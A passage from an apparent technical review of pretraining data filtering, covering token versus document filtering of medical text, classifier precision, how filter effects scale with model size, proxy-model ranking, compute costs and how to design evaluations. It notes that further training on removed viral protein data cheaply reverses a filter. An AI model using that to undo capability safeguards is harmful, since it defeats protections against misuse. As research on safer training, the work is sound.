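The researchers trained models with 521 million parameters, filtering out between 3% and 50% of tokens. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally bad at predicting medical text, token filtering did less harm to their prediction of biology papers. At the largest model size, token filtering left the model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

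Prediction loss can overstate how well loss masking works, because a model never trained to predict medical tokens will predict them badly whether or not it can use the information. Rathi and Radford therefore also fine-tuned their largest models to answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but did not affect other sciences or the humanities. A language model also graded answers to health questions that people often search for, and it judged the models trained with token filtering correct at least ten times less often than the unfiltered one. Their answers misused medical words, and one began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They followed ordinary instructions about as well as the unfiltered model.

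### Recognising what the filter removed

A developer may want a model that lacks knowledge of a subject but can still detect questions about it and decline to answer them. Rathi and Radford trained a probe on each model's internal activations to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

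They then fine-tuned the chat versions of their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

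A model trained without medical text can still recognise it, which seems to conflict with the finding that filtering toxic text weakens a model's ability to recognise toxicity. Rathi and Radford explain the difference by what each task requires. The model can detect medical text because the words are unfamiliar. Insults consist mostly of words the model has often met in harmless sentences, so it has to learn how words combine to form an insult, and a toxicity filter removes the examples it would learn this from.

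If the researchers are right, filtered models should do badly when both options are unfamiliar. To test this, they trained probes to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease, and the filtered models did struggle. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble teaching it to answer questions about the brain and refuse questions about infections.

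O'Brien and colleagues give a different reason, based on the distinction between knowledge and propensities, which are tendencies such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Knowledge of a technical subject is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so a model can't fill the gap left by removing that part. A model can show a propensity without precise facts, using ordinary language that no filter could remove. This would explain why, in the experiments of Maini and colleagues, models trained on filtered text sometimes became easier to lead into harmful answers.

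They tested the idea on two models from that earlier project, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to push into harmful behaviour by further training, and examples in the prompt drew out that behaviour more easily on average. This fits the distinction between knowledge and propensity, but the evidence is limited because the models in the two experiments differ in size, training text and fine-tuning as well as in what the filter targeted. No one has yet compared filtering for knowledge with filtering for a propensity in otherwise identical models.

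### The price of catching nearly everything

A filter for dangerous knowledge needs high recall, even if that lowers its precision, because a few missed documents can undo much of its effect. Glarou and Jaggi's classifier illustrates the trade-off because they used it at several thresholds. It is a simple model, trained on 50,000 documents, that scores how medical each document is. The next table shows what happens to every 100 medical documents in the corpus. The middle row uses the threshold with the best F1, 0.78, and its precision of 0.72 is calculated from that F1 and the recall.

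| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Medical documents removed | Other documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 51% | 0.94 | 51 | 3 |
| Best F1 | 85% | 0.72 | 85 | 33 |
| Wide | 99% | 0.45 | 99 | 121 |

The researchers filtered the corpus with the wide threshold, and 55 of every 100 documents it removed were not medical. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one removes about one more non-medical document for each additional medical one, and moving from the middle one to the wide one removes about six. Another language model labelled the documents, and its labels agreed well but not perfectly with the researchers' hand labels, so some of the filter's apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

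Other filtering errors depend on how the target is defined. *DETER* counts virology and anatomy as medical, but not psychology, public health or pregnancy, so removing a page on how a disease spreads through a city can count as an error. A developer who filters out weapons knowledge similarly has to decide which vaccine research belongs in that category. *Deep Ignorance* avoids this decision by using WMDP-Bio to define the target.

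Precision also depends on how common the target is. If π is the share of documents on the target subject, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other documents that the filter wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A hypothetical filter catches 98% of target documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its precision is 91% if a third of all documents are targets, but 17% if only one in a hundred is. A test set with a high share of target documents therefore makes a filter look more precise than it will be on the web, where they are rarer.

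The word list in *Deep Ignorance* shows this effect. In testing, it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% on research papers alone, or 44% when the test also included web pages. More than a third of the documents in that test were on target. To train the classifier, the team also used Llama to label about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged, and Llama labeled only 11% of them as on target. If that sample is typical, about 30 million of the 35 million pretraining documents that the word list removed were off target. Many of these were probably about medicine or general biology, because the list contained ordinary biomedical terms such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

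This barely showed up in the general tests in *Deep Ignorance*, which claims no collateral loss only for abilities unrelated to biology. *DETER* measures the neighbouring subject separately. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. The document filter removed 20% of the tokens. The token filter, which Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt from Rathi and Radford's description, hid 15% of them, or 20% for the largest model.

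| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Document filter: other subjects | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology | Token filter: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +2.47 | +0.61 | −0.05 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
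| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

The document filter also caused unintended loss outside medicine, mostly in biology. For every point of loss it added in medicine, it added between a quarter and a third of a point in biology and almost nothing elsewhere.

In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, token filtering removed about twice as much medical capability as document filtering, but the ratio of biology lost to medicine lost hardly changed. This is weaker support for token filtering than Rathi and Radford's result, in which it spared biology. It doesn't refute that result, because Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at equal loss of medical capability, and Glarou and Jaggi did not. A document filter strict enough to remove as much medical capability as the token filter did might have harmed biology more than the token filter did.

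Neither study shows why filtering lowers biology performance. The filter may have removed biology pages by mistake, in which case a more precise classifier would help. Or models may learn some of their biology from medical pages that the filter correctly removed, in which case no classifier could prevent the loss. Training another model with only the non-medical removed documents added back could distinguish these causes.

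Rathi and Radford's results suggest that more training compute can make up for part of the damage filtering does to other capabilities. When they filtered very aggressively, larger models came closer to predicting medical text poorly and everything else well. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the target text but leaves some of the other text, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from that. At any given size, though, more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

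## Do results from small models hold for large ones?

Results from small models often don't hold for large ones. In most published experiments, the text that a filter discards becomes more useful as models grow, so a test on a small model tends to underestimate what a large one would lose. The experiments stop at a few billion parameters because few teams can afford to train larger models several times.

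Most of the experiments described so far used models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion, of which it uses about 23 billion for each token. It was trained on more than 40 times as many tokens as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### When the best quality filter is no filter

A Stanford team found the clearest reversal, which it reported in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* in May 2026. The team wanted to know the lowest loss that any amount of computation could get out of a body of text. If *L*(*D*, *M*, *N*) is the loss on held-out text of a model with *M* parameters, trained on dataset *D* for *N* steps, that lowest loss is

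$$L^{*}(D) = \min_{M,N} L(D, M, N)$$

They compared this number for raw and filtered text. Training on all of Common Crawl many times is too expensive, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a pool of 240 trillion and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it requires or removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Requires at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
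| Repetition | Removes documents with many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Requires a high score from a language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Combines these three rules with similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Adds deduplication and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, making many passes over the text. They averaged the loss over three held-out sets: English C4, FineWeb's educational subset, and a collection of synthetic texts. All three are cleaner than raw web pages, so the test should, if anything, favour the filtered versions.

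With little training computation, the raw sample gave the worst models. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample. In models with at least 330 million parameters, raw text gave better results than every filter after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample.

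The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which may be too few for a fair comparison. The team therefore expanded that filtered dataset to 100 million tokens, and raw text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They also mixed in web pages with the words of each page in random order. This made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had on the raw sample alone. The exception was the run with eight times as much shuffled text as raw sample, which the team stopped while the model was still improving. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" near "France", and a large enough model can apparently use that without learning to write in random order.

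This result applies to developers who have run short of text. Developers with more text than they have the computing power to train on must choose a subset anyway, and the team expects filtering to remain important for them.

To find out when it would be worth training on the whole web, they repeated the comparison between raw text and RefinedWeb with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model did better on raw text than on filtered text after about one pass over the raw text with the 670-million-token sample, three passes with 2 billion tokens, and ten with 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model did better on raw text with the smallest sample but never with the largest. The more text there is, the larger the model has to be before filtering hurts it.

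The team extrapolated these crossing points to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, fixing either the number of training tokens per parameter at 600 or the number of passes at four. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations. The team estimates that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because both extrapolate the same measurements from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many. The team also notes that the models were all dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token, unlike Beam and many other recent models, and that they had no training after pretraining. It adds that the full crawl has a larger share of duplicates than a small sample, and that newer crawls have more text written by AI.

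False text is another exception. A model of any size will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if that claim appears often enough in its training data. To look for such text, the team had a language model judge web pages that matched exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The check was small and covered subjects that few people have a reason to lie about.

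Reflection found a milder version of the same trend while preparing Beam. Larger models did best with looser filters, but some filtering still helped. The company sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers of equal size and tested how many of the top tiers to keep for a fixed number of training tokens. The smallest test models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. Reflection kept nine for the real run because it would be far larger than any test.

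### A filter whose effect grows with size

If large models learn more from discarded text, a filter meant to remove a capability should remove more of it from a large model. The best measurements of this come from models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters, and biologists use such models to design proteins. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data because a model that predicts them well could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

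In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions tested this kind of filter on models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the database.

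One test asked the models to predict how mutations change what a protein does, scored by the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements. Training without any viral proteins reduced how much the model improved with size on viral proteins, but barely changed its improvement on others. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered model gained 0.196 on viral proteins, while the filtered model gained 0.071, about 36% as much. On all other proteins, they gained 0.232 and 0.231, respectively.

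The loss on viral sequences also grew with each increase in model size, while the loss on other sequences stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's. On a third test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the two largest filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered models.

Further training on the removed sequences reversed most of the filter's effect. The cost rose with model size but was still under 80 US dollars at 3 billion parameters, excluding the work of collecting the data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering suppresses the capability selectively but is not a robust safeguard on its own.

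Each model was trained only once, and all the models came from a single family, so the differences between neighbouring sizes are uncertain. Training also stopped after 150,000 steps, while the original models had trained for 500,000. At the two largest sizes the damage was still increasing when training ended, so a full-length run would probably show more damage.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical tokens set larger language models back further, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another study with the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The document filter in *DETER*, however, did about as much damage to medical answers at 113 million parameters as at 1 billion.

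### Why the two results fit together

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* seems to recommend against filters at scale, while the protein study found that a filter worked better at scale. These findings are compatible because the total loss *T* of a capability *c* rises with model size in both cases. *T* is the unfiltered model's score minus the filtered model's, and it rises because larger models get more out of the text that the filter would have removed. In the Stanford experiments, *c* is the prediction of ordinary text, and *T* is negative for small models, which the filter helps, and positive for large ones. In the protein experiments, *c* is skill with viral proteins, and *T* starts small and grows. The increase is a drawback for a developer who filters for quality, but it helps one who wants the model not to learn a subject.

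The filters also differ in how much data they remove. The quality filters removed between 50% and 98% of all tokens, so a large model trained on the rest soon runs short of new text. The viral filter removed less than 5% of the entries, so the models had nearly as much to learn from and kept their other abilities.

Even so, *T* might not keep growing. A very capable model might infer some of the removed material from related text that the filter left in. The filtered protein models did this to a degree, since they still improved on viral proteins as they grew. At 3 billion parameters, that transfer gave them about a third of the improvement. Neither study can show whether that share would rise in a model a hundred times larger. If it did, a filter for dangerous knowledge would start to lose its effect.

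### Skills that small models never learn

An ablation on a small model can also fail in a simpler way, when the small model lacks the skill to begin with. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that for rare skills this isn't a matter of training for longer. They start from the usual formula for how loss falls with the number of parameters *M* and the number of training tokens *K*:

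$$L(M,K) = L_0 + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{K^{\beta}}$$

With unlimited text, the last term disappears, but the middle one stays. Their α is about 0.46, so a model with ten times as many parameters has a middle term 2.9 times smaller. A small model therefore never reaches the loss of a much larger one, and must predict some of the data less well.

To find out which part, they built a toy model that learns many tasks at once and has room for only a fixed number of features, which are the separate patterns that the tasks require. They proved that the best such model keeps the features with the highest utility, where the utility of feature *j* of task *k* is the task's frequency times the feature's importance:

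$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

Suppose that one task makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 1%, and that in each task the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's utility is its importance times its task's share of the data, the most important feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.01, while the ninth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.011. A model with room for nine features will use all of them for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one, though it could easily have learned the rare task if trained on that task alone.

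Huang and colleagues confirmed this ordering in experiments with 32 tasks, where training up to ten times longer did not help. They found that a small model learns something each time the rare task appears, but updates from common tasks then overwrite it, so the model starts again from almost nothing the next time. A larger model has mostly finished learning the common tasks, so their updates are weak and what it learned about the rare task survives until the next example.

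They then trained real language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of web text mixed with two artificial tasks. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about 1,000 times per batch of training text to once in ten batches. The rarer the task, the larger a model had to be to learn it well enough to solve new examples.

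These language models trained for only about 50,000 steps, so the claim that small models fail however long they train rests on the formula and the toy model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold indefinitely. The weaker claim, that small models fail to learn rare tasks in the training time they usually get, has direct support and is enough to make filter tests on small models unreliable.

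A filter can't remove a skill that the unfiltered model lacks, so *T* is about zero whatever text the filter discards, as with the rarest grammatical constructions. In the protein study, filtering had no statistically significant effect on mutation-test scores for viral proteins in models of up to 150 million parameters, but it lowered the score by 0.068 at 650 million and by 0.124 at 3 billion. A team that tested only models of up to 150 million parameters would have reported that the filter left this skill intact.

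When the small baseline lacks the skill, the developer can either train a larger model or make the skill more common in the training text. Huang and colleagues suggest that making the skill more common can be the more efficient way to teach it. In an ablation, the developer would add extra examples to the pool before filtering, so that the small baseline learns the skill and the filter has something to remove. No one seems to have tried this, and the measured loss of skill would apply to the enriched text, not to the original.

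### How well do small models rank corpora?

Developers often only want to know which of two filters to use, and a proxy model could get that right while being wrong about the size of the difference between them.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this by training 1,050 models. They used 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Some corpora were popular web collections, some were the same collection without its code or its Reddit posts, and others had passed through quality filters of different strictness. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of corpora, the researchers checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the 1-billion-parameter models, and called the share of correct picks the decision accuracy:

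$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } (s_A - s_B)(t_A - t_B) > 0}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

For each pair of corpora, the test is whether the small models' scores favour the same corpus as the large models' average scores. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Models with 150 million parameters, which need only about 2% of the computation, were right about 80% of the time. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong. Fitting a curve to several small sizes and extrapolating did no better than ranking the corpora at one size.

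The 80% figure is for an average over ten tests, and individual tests differ a lot. Tiny models were enough to predict the ranking on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but predicting it on HellaSwag, which covers everyday scenes, took much larger models. Rankings on SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, were hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves were of any use. A developer who relies on small models will therefore see a filter's effect on school science long before its effect on social reasoning. Matlin and colleagues found that these two abilities depend on different kinds of text.

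Part of the problem is that accuracy is a coarse measure. A small model may give the right answer a probability of 20% after training on one corpus and 10% after training on another, and get the question wrong both times. Magnusson and colleagues found that, in small models, comparing these probabilities works at least as well as comparing accuracy. This method made five benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming tests, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computation of the large runs.

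Filter tests are probably harder than this average suggests. Small models ranked corpora best when the scores were far apart and varied little between seeds. Two thresholds of the same filter produce much closer scores than two unrelated corpora, and scores from identical 1-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The target models also had only 1 billion parameters. Reflection, which was preparing a much larger model, reports little signal from test models with fewer than 500 million active parameters (those used for any one token).

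Reflection had many small midtraining datasets to judge. It tested each one by training a small model on text drawn half from that dataset and half from the mixture used in its previous large run. The fixed half keeps the small model generally competent and makes the runs comparable. It also shows whether the new data interferes with skills that the old mixture teaches.

The same design could compare a filtered and an unfiltered version of one source. A source that will supply 2% of the final mixture makes up 50% of the test mixture, so the test will exaggerate the filter's effect on the finished model. The fixed half may also teach the skill that the filter removes, which would make the effect look smaller. The design is therefore good for choosing between the two versions but poor for estimating how much the finished model will lose.

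### What the runs cost, and which to run first

Magnusson and colleagues estimate the computation for a training run as 6 × *M* × *K* operations, where *M* is the number of parameters and *K* the number of tokens. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 34% of its maximum speed and costs 4 US dollars an hour. Together, these give the approximate costs below. The first four rows use 100 tokens per parameter, and the last uses the model size and training length of the runs in *Deep Ignorance*.

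| Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 15 billion | 11 | $45 |
| 400 million | 40 billion | 80 | $320 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 500 | $2,000 |
| 3 billion | 300 billion | 4,500 | $18,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 19,000 | $75,000 |

A mid-sized run like the last one would cost about $26,000, assuming the chips reach half their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour. Because of those assumptions, the estimate is good only to within a factor of about three, and it leaves out salaries, failed runs and running the filter. The experiments behind *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* took more than 20,000 hours in total on the newer H200 chip, or over $100,000 at the $5 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. At the rates in the table, the 10³⁰ operations in that paper's projection would cost about $3 trillion.

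Suppose a developer has $50,000 and wants to know what a filter removes. The cheapest steps, which need no model training, are to test the classifier on labelled text, read a sample of what it discards, and list the skills that seem to be at risk. Testing can also rule out weak classifiers. When Reflection compared quality classifiers, the one that agreed best with careful judgements of quality also produced the best models.

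Training unfiltered models first, at 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, costs about $2,400 and shows the size at which each listed skill rises clearly above chance. Below that size, a comparison can't show whether the filter removes the skill, because even the unfiltered model doesn't score clearly above chance. Training the filtered model first would risk paying for such a comparison.

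If the skills are present at 1 billion parameters, the developer can spend the next $10,000 on a filtered model, a random-removal model and a second seed for all three conditions at that size. These runs show whether filtering causes a loss larger than the noise between seeds, and whether any loss comes from having less text or from which text the filter removed. For another $640, the developer can train the filtered and random-removal models at 400 million parameters to see whether the loss grows or shrinks with size.

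The remaining money covers one unfiltered and one filtered model at 3 billion parameters, which together cost $36,000. This step is the most expensive and, without repeats, the least precise, but it is the only one that tests whether the trend from the smaller sizes continues. If the skills being tested appear only at 3 billion parameters, the developer should skip the repeats at 1 billion and train this pair instead, though it can reveal only a large loss of skill.

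If the finished model will have to repeat its training text many times, the small runs should repeat theirs as often, as Reflection's did.

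## Which evaluations reveal what a filter removes?

Two carefully matched models can get similar scores if none of the tests involve the skill that one of them lacks. General benchmarks often miss a lost skill because they average over many skills and contain few questions on any one of them. A developer is more likely to find the lost skill by reading the discarded text, listing what it could have taught, and choosing a test for each item.

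### Why an average can miss a large loss

Before a developer can filter a web page, software has to extract the text from the page's HTML and drop the menus and other clutter. This step acts like a filter, because whatever the software leaves out never reaches the model. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three common tools: resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. JusText generally deletes tables, trafilatura reformats them but can lose the contents of the cells, and resiliparse keeps the contents but sometimes runs columns together.

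One experiment compared text-extraction tools by running each on the same web pages, putting the output through the same quality filter, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens of each result. The models averaged 42.6 for resiliparse, 41.9 for trafilatura and 41.2 for jusText on 22 standard tests. Repeated runs of 1-billion-parameter models had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points on the same average, so these gaps could be due to chance.

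In a separate experiment, they collected web pages that contain data tables and extracted the text with each tool. They trained models on a mixture of 20% table pages and 80% ordinary web text, and tested them on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. A model trained without the table pages scored 1.1, even with twice as many tokens.

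The gap of about 10 points between the best and worst tools is an average over seven ways of laying out a table in the prompt. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*, a news article on the study, reports a lead of up to 15 points for some layouts. The test had only 100 questions and the team trained each model once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But Resiliparse was also well ahead when table pages made up 10% or 50% of the mixture, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

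The study gave the table test to different models from those that scored alike on the standard tests. It also compared two existing models on both. DCLM-7B, an open model, averaged 56.0 on the standard tests, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.5. On table questions, they scored 5.0 and 29.3, respectively.

An average hides a gap like this because it divides every change by the number of tests. If Δ*ₖ* is the change on test *k*, the average over *K* tests changes by

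$$\Delta_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

If a 10-point loss affected only one of 22 tests, the average would fall by less than half a point, which is smaller than the noise between runs. Losing a skill that none of the tests cover wouldn't change the average at all. *AICC* (2025), another study of extraction, reports that models trained on four web corpora averaged between 49.1 and 50.8 across 13 benchmarks. A 22-point gap on a single benchmark, with no difference on the other twelve, would produce the same range.

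### Building the tests from the discarded text

The developer first draws a random sample of the discarded text and another of the text the filter kept. Longer documents should be proportionally more likely to be chosen, because a model learns from individual tokens. The developer keeps both samples, and any near copies, out of every model's training data. If a kind of text makes up a share *q* of the discarded text, a sample of *n* documents misses it entirely with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a kind that makes up 1%, a sample of 300 documents has a 5% chance of missing it, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten examples.

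The next step is to label each document by topic, style, dialect and purpose. A classifier such as WebOrganizer can label the topic and format of a web page. Labeling dialect takes people who speak it, because automatic dialect labels work poorly on web pages. Purpose matters because a page that insults a group and a page that quotes the insult to condemn it may use the same words. The developer shouldn't use the filter's own classifier to label documents, because the labels would repeat its mistakes.

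The labels from the two samples show which kinds of text the filter removed more often than chance would. If the filter discards a share *d* of all tokens, and text of type *t* makes up a share *Dₜ* of the discarded sample and *Kₜ* of the kept sample, the filter removed this share of type *t*:

$$r_t = \frac{d\,D_t}{d\,D_t + (1-d)\,K_t}$$

Suppose that a filter discards 20% of a corpus. News reports make up 30% of both a sample of the discarded text and a sample of the kept text, so the filter removed 20% of them, as random removal of the same amount of text would have. Pages built around tables make up 8% of the discarded sample and 1% of the kept one, so the filter removed 67% of them. Reading tables is therefore a skill to test, though the remaining third of the table pages might be enough to teach it.

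For each overrepresented kind of text, the developer then lists what a model could learn from it. Table pages could teach a model to look up a cell, compare two rows or add up a column. The list should be broad, because the connection between a kind of text and a skill isn't always obvious. Matlin and colleagues, for example, found that fiction in a customer-support format had the most influence on a test of social reasoning.

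Each skill on the list needs a test. If no existing dataset fits, the developer can write questions from the held-out sample. For example, a prompt could include a discarded table and a question about one of its cells, so that the test measures reading rather than memory. Questions about factual knowledge should cover facts that appear in several discarded documents, since no model was trained on the held-out page. The unfiltered baseline has to score above chance, or the test can't show that filtering removed the skill.

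Scoring rules need checking too. Li, Gardner and colleagues found that an existing version of the table test turned each answer into a list before comparing it with the correct one. The list's brackets and quotation marks counted as part of the answer, so a wrong one-word answer still matched four of the five tokens. A model that always gave short wrong answers would have scored well, so the team changed the rule.

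The developer then adds tests of neighbouring skills to measure how much the filter harms them too. For a medical filter, the neighbouring skill is biology, and for a toxicity filter it could be sentiment or sarcasm. Finally, the test set needs controls, which test skills that a model is no more likely to learn from the discarded text than from the rest of the corpus.

The extraction study's experiments with computer code show why controls matter. The team mixed in web pages containing code, extracted with each tool, and tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. When they trained models from scratch, the jusText version scored 16.1 and the resiliparse version 18.1. But the jusText model was worse overall, averaging 40.4 on standard tests compared with 44.0 for resiliparse, and scoring 33.2 on MMLU compared with 41.8. When they instead changed only the last 200 billion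 tokens of a stronger model's training, the jusText version scored 21.4 on HumanEval compared with 25.0 for resiliparse, while their standard averages were close, at 54.0 and 54.7. This second comparison is much better evidence that jusText, which often deletes code blocks, had removed something specific to code.

### Datasets for seven capabilities

For toxicity identification, the choice of dataset can determine the result. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter barely affected scores on ToxiGen but clearly lowered them on DynaHate. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes another dataset, Latent Hatred, which contains 22,056 tweets from the accounts of US extremist groups. Of these, 6,346 express hate indirectly, and each comes with a written statement of what it implies. The dataset would be suitable for testing whether a filtered model still understands insults that contain no offensive word.

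A model might also lose the ability to recognise one kind of toxicity but not others. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) provides three datasets in which annotators marked which of 15 kinds applied to each example, so a developer can score each kind separately. *ToxiREX* (2026) is a dataset on toxic reasoning in context. Context matters because the same sentence can be an insult in one conversation and a joke in another.

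RealToxicityPrompts is still a common test of toxic generation, but its results depend on the task. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) tested five chat models on four safety benchmarks. When the models summarised the harmful inputs instead of responding to them, the benchmarks' classifiers flagged more of the output on three of the four. When GPT-4o rewrote the RealToxicityPrompts inputs in the vocabulary of finance, sports, chemical engineering or social media, Perspective API flagged less. Gugg and colleagues conclude that classifiers miss toxicity in specialised vocabulary, but the models may also have written milder text in reply to the rewritten prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Either way, a developer should test with the tasks and subjects the finished model will handle.

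The largest recent resource for AAE comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Its dataset, REAL-AAE, has 17,479 real tweets, each with a translation into Standard American English (SAE) and a translation back. The paper cites evidence that AAE produced by rules or models from standard English underestimates how badly models handle the real dialect. To measure a model's preference, the researchers split each tweet into a context *x* and a continuation *y* and calculate

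$$b = \log P(y_{\text{AAE}} \mid x_{\text{AAE}}) - \log P(y_{\text{SAE}} \mid x_{\text{AAE}})$$

A positive *b* means the model assigns a higher probability to an AAE continuation than to an SAE one after an AAE context. Six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters all assigned higher probability to SAE continuations, even after AAE contexts. The measure needs no instructions, so it also works on a model that has only been pretrained. Gemini wrote the SAE versions, which may bias the measure because language models may find text by another model easy to predict. Comparing *b* between the filtered and unfiltered models should cancel much of this effect.

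*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) uses 100 excerpts from recorded interviews, because tweets and song lyrics are often stylised. The *EnDive* benchmark (2025) compares models across several dialects of English.

| Capability | Measure | Current dataset | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity identification | AUC-ROC, for each kind of toxicity | DynaHate, Latent Hatred, the 15-label sets from *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* | An easy dataset hides the loss |
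| Toxic generation | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation, checked by human raters | RealToxicityPrompts | The filter's own classifier may be the grader |
| Dialect understanding | Preference *b*, and the rise in loss on paired AAE and SAE text | REAL-AAE, interview excerpts from De Timmerman and colleagues | Synthetic dialect understates the problem |
| Text about identity groups | Rise in loss for each group, and how often the model writes about it | BOLD | A small rise in loss can hide a severe bias |
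| Specialist knowledge | Accuracy above chance, and loss on correct answers | WMDP-Bio without its guessable questions, MMLU by subject | A model can guess answers from their wording |
| Code and tables | Share of programs that pass their tests, and share of correct answers | HumanEval, WikiTableQuestions | Small models score near zero, and scoring rules can reward wrong answers |
| Informal text | Loss on unedited posts | Tweets in REAL-AAE, Veloso and colleagues' slang sentences | Posts differ from web pages in topic as well as style, and old posts may be in the training data |

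The row on informal text is the weakest because neither dataset tests casual writing in general. A developer who needs such a test should collect posts written after the training data ends.

### Loss on held-out discarded text

The developer can also test the models on the held-out sample of discarded text. This involves calculating each model's loss for each label, then comparing the filtered model with the one trained after random removal. The test takes little compute and works even for small models that answer most questions at random. It can show, for instance, that filtering made a model much worse at predicting forum slang but not recipes.

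A rise in loss doesn't show that the model has lost a skill. A model that has seen few medical papers will predict their abbreviations and section headings poorly, as well as their facts, and a filtered model in *DETER* relearned the style of such papers without learning the answers to medical questions. The strictest filter in Welbl and colleagues' experiment sharply raised loss on toxic text but only slightly weakened the model's ability to recognize toxicity. Some of the discarded text, such as advertising spam, is also worthless, so predicting it badly doesn't make the model less useful.

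The held-out sample can also make the unfiltered model look more capable than it is. If near copies of the held-out pages remain in the corpus, that model may have memorised them, and the gap between the two models will then partly reflect memorisation.

### How a severe bias can leave almost no trace in loss

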